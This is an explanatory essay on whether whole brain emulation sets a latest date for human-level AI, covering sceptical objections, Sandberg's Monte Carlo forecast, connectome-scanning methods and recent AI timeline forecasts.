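# Three objections to near-term brain emulation: stalled trends, required biological detail, and limits of simulation

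## What is the argument for a latest date, and where can it be resisted?

Whole brain emulation, also called "uploading", is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Engineers would preserve a brain, image its structure in very fine detail, turn the images into a computer model and run the model, which should then behave much as the brain would have. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

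Some forecasters care about brain emulation because they think it sets a latest date for human-level machine intelligence. Researchers might fail for decades to design an intelligent program, but the human brain is a working example of general intelligence, and they can copy it if all else fails. Human-level AI should then arrive no later than the scanners and computers needed to make the copy.

Sceptics mostly expect the trends in scanning and computing to stall, think a brain emulation needs far more biological detail than forecasters assume, or think a computer cannot reproduce a brain at all. Each of these objections is harder to prove than it first appears.

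### How to copy a brain

Neurons are the cells that do most of the signalling in a brain. A neuron adds up the signals it receives from other neurons and fires when the total passes a threshold, sending a short electrical pulse along its output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other cells. The pulse makes each receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength and change with use. These changes are called plasticity, and learning depends on them.

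In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that the human brain has about a hundred billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, or some 500 trillion synapses in total. He assumed that signals cross each synapse about a hundred times a second on average. He thought most of his figures were more likely to be too high than too low.

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986 and now have several for the adult fruit fly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the largest human volume imaged at synaptic resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they had identified in it.

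The process starts with a dead brain and leaves nothing usable of it. Technicians fix the brain chemically, or cool it to a glass-like state, and cut it into slices that may be only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They photograph the slices with electron microscopes, which can show single synapses. Software then lines up the photographs and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.

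At this point they have a wiring diagram. To make it run, modellers must specify how strongly each synapse acts and in which direction, how readily each neuron fires, and how all of this changes with experience. Electron microscope images contain very little of the molecular information that determines these values. One remedy is expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses and labelled proteins. Another is to record living brains and fit the model to the recordings. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed scanning, interpretation and simulation as the required capabilities, and expected to set the model's values from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues rank recording living brains equally with mapping structure and running the model.

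Recording every neuron in a living mammal may remain infeasible for a long time. One plan is therefore to study worms, flies and young fish to learn how a circuit's structure predicts its activity, and then apply that knowledge to maps of bigger brains. A 2026 forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, similarly divides the problem into scanning and "functionalization", and treats the two as largely independent.

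The finished model needs something to sense and something to move, which could be a robot or a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Philosophers who regard the body as part of the mind sometimes count this need against emulation. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, is sceptical of emulation on other grounds, but he thinks that anyone able to copy an entire brain will find the inputs and outputs a small problem by comparison, and that seems right.

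### Emulation and simulation

A program can behave like a person without being an emulation of one. A simulation, in the weak sense of the word, matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one. The diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain.

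Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in mathematical form. Let a system have a state x(t) and a rule f that produces the next state from the current one and the input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, to within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its update rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

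Requiring an emulation to match the original brain's behavior exactly asks too much. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy no longer behaves like the original. Brains work despite their own noise, so a weaker requirement is that the model's errors stay smaller than that noise. The copy's behavior will then differ from the original's but stay within the range of what the original could have done.

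A model's level of detail is the finest biological unit it represents, which can be anything from a group of neurons to a single molecule. Modellers can leave out everything below a given level if there is scale separation, meaning that a few summary numbers capture everything the smaller parts contribute to the larger ones. For example, someone emulating an old computer can copy what happens to the bits and ignore the currents in the circuits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation. Whether brains have it, and at what level, is an open question on which Zanichelli and colleagues found that experts disagree widely.

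### From a copy to a latest date

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the reasoning out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. A defeater is anything that keeps people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. He argues that the brain is a machine because every organ seems to consist of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways, and the brain appears to be no exception. He infers the capacity to emulate it from the claim that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and adds that progress in modelling biological machines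 shows no sign of a limit. He makes the step from emulation to AI true more or less by definition, since an emulation reproduces a person's approximate patterns of behaviour and he treats intelligence, for this argument, as a matter of behaviour.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean "within centuries", and he had the impression that most neuroscientists thought the shorter estimates overoptimistic. A forecast of decades needs a further argument, which Nick Bostrom supplies. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he held that emulation would take very sophisticated technology "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, gives his view that scanning, the translation of scans into models, and computing hardware can all reach the required level through incremental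 progress, very roughly by mid-century. If so, a forecaster can estimate a date by extending the trend lines to the required level, which wouldn't be possible if emulation depended on an insight nobody has had yet.

No breakthrough would be necessary, because copying a brain does not require understanding it. On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, it requires a complete list of parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but no theory of why a piece of cortex has the layout it has. Suppose that synchronised rhythms across the brain help to bind concepts together. A model with the right neurons and connections would produce those rhythms even if its builders had never heard of them.

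This argument is good for the brain's large-scale organisation but weaker for its parts. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulators need some functional understanding, if only to know which data matter. Mandelbaum restates the claim that no breakthrough is needed, but adds in a footnote that this assumes neuroscience can make sense of the connectome without a conceptual breakthrough of its own. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still class the inference of function from structure as unsolved. More data may well solve it, but progress on it can't be projected from a doubling time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* makes human-scale emulation depend on "continued technological breakthroughs" as well as on industrial organisation. This is strictly compatible with Bostrom's claim, which was about theory, but it still makes a date hard to extrapolate.

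If the premises hold, the date at which emulation works is a latest date for human-level AI, because emulation is one of several routes to it. Chalmers also lists direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, and he leaves open which route will succeed first. If emulation first works at date E and the earliest of the other routes works at date R, human-level AI becomes possible at min(E, R), which cannot be later than E.

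The chance of human-level AI by a given year is at least as high as the chance of emulation by that year. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the roadmap, has put even odds on emulation by 2064, an estimate that Mandelbaum cites. Anyone who accepts that estimate must also give at least even odds to human-level AI by 2064, even if they expect little from machine learning.

Bostrom used the same kind of reasoning about computing power in 1998. Simulating every neuron separately is one way to get an intelligent system, but it takes more computing power than a shortcut would. The amount it needs is therefore an upper limit on what intelligence requires.

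The argument for a latest date does not imply that emulation will come first. In The Conversation, Bostrom expected work on emulation to lead to AI that borrows some of the brain's principles before any emulation ran. People who expect AI to arrive before emulation, just as aeroplanes flew long before anyone could build a bird, can still accept the latest date.

### What each objection has to prove

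Someone who expects the trends to stall is denying that the capacity to emulate a brain will come before long. A slowdown is not enough to support this, because it delays the date without removing it. If computers or scanners still have to improve by a factor G, and their performance doubles every d years, the wait is d × log₂(G) years. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if performance doubles annually and fifty if it doubles every five years.

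To reject a latest date, the sceptic has to show that improvement will stop before it reaches what an emulation needs. That requires knowing both where the trend ends and how large the remaining gap is. A physical limit on chips is no objection if chips can meet the requirement before reaching that limit. The sceptic must also show that the gap can't be closed by buying more chips and microscopes and running them in parallel. Scanning need not be fast either, since Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a preserved brain, unlike a living one, can stay under the microscopes for as long as the job takes.

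The objection from biological detail challenges the same premise by raising the requirement for emulation, without disputing the trends. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to include molecular detail and that this makes the project infeasible. A case like his has two parts. One is that the detail matters, so that omitting it or averaging over it would spoil the behaviour. Showing that the detail exists, or even that disturbances at that scale sometimes have visible effects, is not enough to establish this. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, but they still think that scale separation may well hold at some level below the neuron.

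The other half of the argument is that the required detail lies beyond foreseeable scanning or computing. If the limit is computing, people can wait for faster computers, but these will not recover detail that the scan never captured. Emulation would then depend on whether modellers can infer the missing values from what the scan did capture, such as the type of cell.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no scale separation exists anywhere between the atom and the whole brain. Chalmers's premise might survive this in principle, since he allows physical simulation as fine as one likes, but a model of every atom in a brain could exceed any computer that anyone will ever build, which would in practice amount to a refutation. In less extreme cases, needing more detail makes the latest date later, possibly much later, but does not eliminate it.

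But if a brain cannot be simulated at all, more time will not make emulation possible. Sceptics who hold this view deny either that the brain is a machine or that anyone will ever be able to emulate it. Chalmers cites J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. He also cites Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued that no computational machine could emulate human thinking.

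A process is computable if a step-by-step procedure on an ordinary digital computer can work it out to any chosen accuracy. Sandberg and Bostrom assume only that anything uncomputable in the brain has no relevant effect on behaviour. To reject this assumption, a sceptic must show that the brain contains an uncomputable process, that this process changes what people do, and that no computable approximation comes close enough to produce the same behaviour. Brains tolerate a lot of noise, so the approximation would not have to be very exact.

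Chalmers also replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If brains exploit some exotic quantum process, people can presumably build devices that exploit it too. This is a fair defence of his own conclusion, but it is much less help to a forecaster who relies on a chart of computing speeds, because the chart does not cover a kind of device that nobody has built. Human-level AI would remain possible, but the chart would no longer give a latest date for it.

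The argument for a latest date mostly doesn't depend on whether an emulation would be conscious. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a working emulation might have no mind or intelligence, and so might not count as AI. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The bound would be in doubt if a nonphysical mind steered the brain in ways that no machine could reproduce. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance. He sees little evidence for it but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

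### A working mind or a particular person

The bound requires less than the word "uploading" suggests, which is that a particular person wakes up inside a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn, from an "individual" emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain and resembles that brain more than any other. They leave it to philosophers whether an individual emulation would also *be* the original person. In The Conversation, Bostrom expected the technology to go through a cruder stage first, producing a "distorted human-ish mind". Mandelbaum likewise allows that emulation could yield artificial intelligence even if it preserved nobody's identity.

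The argument for a latest date requires emulating only a generic human mind, not a particular person. This makes it harder for a sceptic to resist, especially by appealing to memory. If scanning destroys whatever stores a person's memories, she cannot be copied, but this threatens the latest date only if the resulting model also cannot think or cannot learn. A human emulation without memories might be something like an infant that somebody has to bring up, which is slow but not hopeless.

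The generic standard is still demanding. It includes learning, so a model with frozen synapses fails it, however well the model reproduces a few seconds of brain activity. In other respects, the standard is looser than the definitions neuroscientists prefer. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons, but a model with fewer would count as AI by Chalmers's definition if it could do everything an average human does.

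### What the three objections leave out

The three objections do not cover all the assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom list. Doubts about trends, detail and simulability correspond roughly to the assumptions that a practical computer can run the model, that scale separation exists, and that brain activity is computable. But the roadmap also assumes that researchers can understand the brain's components well enough to model them accurately, that nobody has to understand the whole, and that an emulation can omit much of the body. Any of these could fail on its own. The assumption about components is the most worrying, because researchers can still infer very little about a circuit's activity from its structure. Even if the scanners were fast enough, the computers big enough and the necessary detail quite modest, researchers might still not know how to interpret the scans.

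Alstott (2014) argues more generally, in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, that most forecasts consider only part of the network of technologies emulation depends on, and that one slow technology in the neglected part could hold up everything else. This objection is hard to answer or to press without a particular bottleneck to examine.

Chalmers's defeaters offer another way to resist the argument. Trends in scanning continue only while people work on scanning, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goals of brain emulation. If funders lose interest, the latest date moves later, unless they lost interest because some other kind of AI had already reached human level, in which case the bound has held.

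## What date does the argument give, and how easily does it move?

Published dates for a human brain emulation run from the late 2040s to the early twenty-second century. Much of that spread comes from a few assumptions that nobody can yet check.

The 2064 estimate that Mandelbaum cites comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014). A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each unknown quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results vary. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures this way. The model is now twelve years old, and he described it as mostly a way of combining his own guesses. But he wrote all the guesses down, so it is still a good way to see what the date depends on.

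### How the model produces a date

Each run of the program goes roughly as follows:

1. It picks the level of detail an emulation needs. The average is a detailed model of the electrical activity inside each neuron, which was the consensus at the 2007 workshop, and a typical run lands within about one level of that on the roadmap's scale. The level determines how many things the computer has to track, and so how much computing power, C, it needs.
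2. It picks a computing budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. It picks a future for the price of computing. Sandberg took historical data on computing performance, drew a random sample from them, and fitted an S-shaped curve, which climbs exponentially and then flattens. If M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, the hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C.
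4. It picks a year in the next three decades when laboratories move from small exploratory scans to industrial ones. Success in scanning a human brain then takes about ten more years, give or take ten.
5. It picks how long neuroscientists need, from the same starting year, to learn to turn a scan into a running model. Sandberg thought this the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.
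6. The emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so its date is the latest of the three.

In the runs that produced an emulation, the median arrival date was 2064, and the middle half of dates fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of an emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of runs, the computing curve flattened too soon for an emulation ever to arrive.

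The median date of 2064 excludes those failed runs. When they are included, 40% of runs produce an emulation by 2064, and half do by the early 2070s. A forecaster who uses the model to set a latest date for human-level AI should therefore give emulation by 2064 a 40% chance, not 50%.

Earlier versions of Sandberg's paper used a dataset by William Nordhaus instead of the later one by Koh and Magee. With the Nordhaus data, hardware never sufficed in 51% of runs, yet the median date among successful runs was 2059, five years earlier than with the Koh and Magee data. This is probably because a low ceiling on computing mostly eliminates the runs that would have finished late. If the failed runs are counted, there is no median date, since fewer than half the runs ever produce an emulation.

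He also tried a plain exponential, with no ceiling on computing, and the median moved later, to 2115. A single exponential has to fit the whole historical record, so it climbs more slowly than the S-curve, which can follow the speed-up in computing after 2000.

| Assumed computing trend | Median arrival, if it arrives | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% of runs |
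| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% of runs |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Never happens |

Sandberg wrote that other data and other curves do not change his conclusions drastically. That is a fair description of the medians of the two S-curves, but it is hard to reconcile with a shift of 51 years.

The historical data also barely constrain where the S-curve flattens. In the main version, the 90% interval for the computing power a dollar will buy in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. Its upper end, about 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second, exceeds a physical limit for a kilogram of matter that Sandberg cites in a footnote. So the model does very little to resolve the main dispute between forecasters and people who expect computing to stall.

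### Where the objections enter

Sandberg's model uses an S-curve to allow for the possibility that the trends stop, and the 20% and 51% failure rates reflect that possibility. Only computing can stall in this way, though. In the model, scanning and neuroscience always succeed eventually, and scanning has no cost limit. Sandberg also left out the price of energy, although most of his emulations used far more power than a brain and a few used more than the world's electricity output at the time.

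He assumed that scanning would start soon and finish quickly, which made it ready in about 2040 on average. This is one reason it was so rarely the last thing to arrive. Alstott's complaint about forecasts that cover only part of the technology applies here too, since the model would miss a bottleneck in preserving whole human brains, for example.

Sandberg's model represents the objection from biological detail by having each run pick the level of detail that emulation requires. More detail requires more computing, and Sandberg found that emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it needed more than about 10²⁷ million instructions per second, which he associates with simulating the brain's proteins. But the level of detail doesn't affect how long the neuroscience or the scanning takes in his model, even though microscopes might have to show the proteins at each synapse rather than just the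 outlines of neurons. The best version of the objection is that a scan will not capture the necessary information at all, and no level of detail in the model represents that possibility.

Sandberg's estimate of the arrival date leaves out the possibility that a brain cannot be simulated. He acknowledged that emulation will never arrive if brains are not computable, scans cannot resolve the relevant data, or some other key assumption is false. He argued that nobody can estimate the probability of this, and that it doesn't affect the arrival date if emulation is feasible.

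That is correct about the date, but a forecaster who wants a bound on AI needs the probability as well. Let f be the chance that emulation is feasible in principle, s the share of runs in which hardware suffices, and F(t) the fraction of successful runs that have finished by year t. The chance of an emulation by year t is then

P(t) = f × s × F(t).

For 2064, s is 0.8 and F is 0.5. Someone who is 70% confident that emulation is feasible should put the chance at 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28%. On the same figures, the chance never rises above 56%, even for much later dates. The probability levels off below 100% for anyone who doubts that emulation is feasible or that computing will go far enough, so the argument gives a firm deadline only to someone who is sure of both.

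### How many years does extra computing cost?

The wait for computing to improve by a factor G is d × log₂(G) years, where d is its doubling time. If an emulation turns out to need k times as much computing power as forecasters assumed, G becomes k × G, which adds d × log₂(k) years. So

extra years = doubling time × log₂(extra computing needed).

The delay caused by a given amount of extra detail does not depend on the budget, today's prices or the original requirement. Two people who disagree about when the hardware will be ready can therefore still agree on the length of that delay.

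If the requirement rises by a factor of 10,000, computing has to double another 13.3 times. At one doubling every two years, that takes about 27 years. Other cases work out as follows:

| Extra computing needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 100 times | 7 years | 13 years | 27 years |
| 10,000 times | 13 years | 27 years | 53 years |
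| 1 million times | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| 1 billion times | 30 years | 60 years | 120 years |

A tenfold error in the estimate of required computing moves the forecast date by only a few years. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole wait. A millionfold increase in computing takes about 20 years if performance doubles annually, but about 80 if it doubles every four years. The date also depends on how much biological detail is needed. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected enough computing for a network of simple spiking neurons by 2019, for detailed electrical models by 2033, and for models that include the brain's metabolism by 2044.

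In the same formula, a budget of $1 billion buys a thousand times as much computing as $1 million. That is equivalent to about ten doublings, or twenty years at a two-year doubling time. The range of budgets in Sandberg's model therefore spreads his hardware dates over roughly two decades, even if nothing else varies.

Running the emulation slowly has a similar effect. Sandberg required it to keep pace with a living brain, but noted that a project willing to accept a slower one could succeed earlier. At a thousandth of normal speed, it would need a thousandth of the processing power, which again brings the date forward by about twenty years. Simulating one day would then take almost three years, so the emulation might help show whether a machine can think, but it would not be much use for paid work.

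The formula holds only while growth is exponential. As growth approaches a ceiling, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if the requirement lies above the ceiling, it is never met. A sceptic can therefore defeat the argument by combining a fairly modest demand for detail with a fairly early stall, even if neither would be enough alone.

A higher computing requirement also delays an emulation only if the hardware then becomes the last thing to arrive. Suppose the hardware would be ready in 2040 but the neuroscience not until 2060. If computing doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase in the requirement moves the hardware to 2053 and leaves the emulation in 2060. A 10,000-fold increase moves the hardware back 27 years to 2067, but delays the emulation by only seven. In general, for a doubling time d and a requirement k times larger, the delay is d × log₂(k) minus the number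 of years the hardware would otherwise have been ready before everything else, or zero if the result is negative.

### Newer forecasts

In Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware was most often the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. It now matters more how long hardware would be ready before the other requirements are met. In the Asimov Press essay on brain emulation, Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, argues that the central difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters correctly. He thinks a large data centre could probably run a human-scale model. If he is right, a moderate increase in the computing requirement might not delay emulation.

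It also makes the date harder to anticipate. Sandberg pointed out that if hardware is the obstacle, people will have plenty of warning, because emulations of small animals will already work while a human one is still too expensive. If neuroscience is the obstacle, a breakthrough may come suddenly, perhaps after the rest of the world has lost interest.

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. That puts the human emulation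 anywhere from the late 2040s to about 2100, a wider span than the middle half of Sandberg's range.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave much the same forecast, with brain simulations of flies and zebrafish in three to eight years and of humans "a few decades away". It adds little independent support because it reports on the project that Schons led, and one of the institute's researchers is a co-author.

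Schons's late-2040s model may also not be enough for the argument. He says a viable emulation must have learning-related changes in the wiring. But the forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets his forecast as describing a model with frozen synapses, which could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn or form new memories. If that reading is right, the late 2040s is a date for something short of a human-level mind, and the bound on AI comes later.

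Schons doubts that AI will shorten his estimates much. He expects it to speed up some steps a great deal, but the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits how fast people can go. The work also requires expensive equipment and skills that take years to learn at the bench.

The memo takes this further and asks how long emulation would take if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. Its author assumes that tracing neurons and correcting the traces would become almost free, which leaves the physical work:

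- Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take three to twelve months, because each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on it.
- Testing the whole procedure on mice would take another two to four months.
- Scanning the human brain would take two to four more, with huge numbers of microscopes working in parallel.

These steps mostly have to happen in order. The author estimates that they would take about six months in total if nearly everything works the first time and the project spends around $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year realistic. The author also predicts that AI will come first, probably within five to ten years, and that nobody will have scanned a human brain by then.

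A timetable like this cannot give a latest date for human-level AI, because it starts with AI that is already beyond human level. If emulation arrives in 2035 only because superintelligent machines did the neuroscience, human-level AI arrived before 2035 and the bound is uninformative. The relevant date is when emulation would work if no such AI came first. Forecasters can still count the help of narrower software, such as the programs that already trace neurons through brain images. Schons's estimate suits the argument better than the memo's, since he expects AI to make little difference.

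### Does anyone still need the bound?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, a latest date of 2048 or 2064 is irrelevant.

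Such forecasts can also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast from the same group, moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. As recently as August, the most bullish member gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

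Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, before METR's estimate. Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

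These dates are close to Schons's late 2040s for emulation, but the milestones differ. Chalmers's standard for AI is an average human, with no limit on cost. The memo estimates that an emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, which would cost far more than five times anyone's salary. The first emulation could therefore meet Chalmers's standard decades before it met the panel's.

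How much emulation adds to a forecast depends on how likely the other routes to AI already are. If a forecaster gives emulation a probability p by some year and the other routes a probability q, and treats the two as independent, the chance of human-level AI by that year is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = q + p × (1 − q).

Emulation adds p × (1 − q) to the total probability. If the other routes have a 98% chance of succeeding by the mid-2060s and emulation has Sandberg's 40%, emulation adds less than one percentage point. If the other routes have a 60% chance, roughly what the expert panel's figures imply for its stricter milestone, emulation adds 16 points, for a total of 76%. The true gain is probably smaller, because a halt in computing progress would delay both emulation and the other routes.

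The bound therefore matters most to people who expect machine learning to stall well short of human ability. They may have good reasons to distrust every trend in AI, but those reasons do not automatically apply to copying a brain. These people need a separate reason to think brain emulation will fail too.

A government halt to AI development could also matter. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause of a few years would make no difference, since emulation is probably decades away. But if a ban on advanced machine learning lasted until the 2060s and did not restrict neuroscience, emulation might reach human level first.

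## Is brain scanning improving fast enough to reach a human brain?

Every date in the last section assumes that somebody will have scanned a human brain by then. The largest nervous system that anyone has fully mapped is a male fruit fly's, which has a volume of about 0.05 cubic millimetres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the scanned volume still has to grow about 22-million-fold. People who expect the trends to stop doubt that it will.

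### How tissue becomes a wiring diagram

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them, a scan needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of about 10 to 20 nanometres. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so nearly all connectomes so far come from electron microscopes.

Before slicing a preserved brain, technicians stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. Some machines collect the slices on a long tape, and the microscope then photographs them one by one. Others photograph the exposed surface of the tissue, shave off a thin layer and repeat. Slices can fold, tear or go missing, and a missing slice leaves a gap in every fibre that passed through it.

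The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces (a split) or joins two neurons into one (a merge). Even rare mistakes are a serious problem because they accumulate along an axon. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon only a millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software makes an average of one mistake per 10,000 images, its chance of following that axon correctly from end to end is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7%. At one mistake per 100,000 images, the chance is 61%. The chance is lower for longer axons, and some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

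Proofreading the local branches of one difficult mouse neuron takes about 40 hours, which costs about $400 with outsourced staff at $10 an hour.

### Cheaper images and fewer corrections

Expansion microscopy makes imaging cheaper. Swelling the tissue by a factor of E in every direction lets a microscope that resolves r nanometres resolve details of r/E nanometres in the original tissue. At 16-fold expansion, the 250-nanometre limit of a light microscope becomes about 16 nanometres. The microscope must then cover E³ times as much volume, or 4,096 times as much at 16-fold expansion. But light microscopes are cheap, expanded tissue is mostly water and nearly transparent, and some microscopes can light up and photograph a whole plane of it at once.

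LICONN, an expansion method published in 2025, produced images good enough to trace every neuron in a sample of mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopy allows.

Cutting the tissue is still a problem. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to divide it into blocks. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, found that nobody had a reliable way to do this, before or after expansion, without losing some fibres at the cut.

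Protein barcodes could help researchers trace a neuron's fibres across gaps. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes PRISM, a method from E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 harmless marker proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Antibodies then reveal which proteins are in each piece of fibre. If the pieces on either side of a gap have the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour.

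Eighteen proteins give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so around 270 would share each barcode, but most of these would be too far apart to confuse. A bigger difficulty is getting the genes into every cell. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream.

Barcodes are also much harder to use in people. Neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain some time before dying. Breeders could perhaps produce mice that make the barcodes from birth, but nobody can do that for a human donor. Savings that depend on barcodes may therefore never apply to a human scan.

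Better software has no such drawback. PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, assembles fragments into many candidate neurons, then uses a second model that processes a larger region to check whether each candidate has a plausible shape. PATHFINDER reportedly increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality electron microscope images, but the gain may be smaller on expanded tissue.

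### The record so far

Mapping the worm's 302 neurons and the 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain each took over a decade, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons, all proofread. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map the largest of any brain to date.

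Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton had published an earlier map of an adult fly's whole central nervous system. Two such maps from separate teams are good evidence that the methods work reliably at this scale.

| Tissue | Neurons | Volume | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm | 302 | Under 0.01 mm³ | Complete since 1986 |
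| Adult fly brain | About 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Complete since 2024 |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 0.054 mm³ | Complete, published 2026 |
| Zebrafish larva brain | About 100,000 | Up to 0.08 mm³ | Traced by software; proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Sample of mouse cortex | About 120,000 | 1 mm³ | About 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Sample of human cortex | About 16,000 cells | 1 mm³ | 104 cells proofread |

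The record for the number of neurons in a complete map has grown about 550-fold in the 40 years since the worm was mapped, doubling every 4.4 years. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system, or 19 more doublings. At the historical pace, that would take 83 years, until about 2110. This trend is weak because it rests on two data points, and nobody spent much money on mapping for most of those years. But it is a reason not to extrapolate from the best recent results alone.

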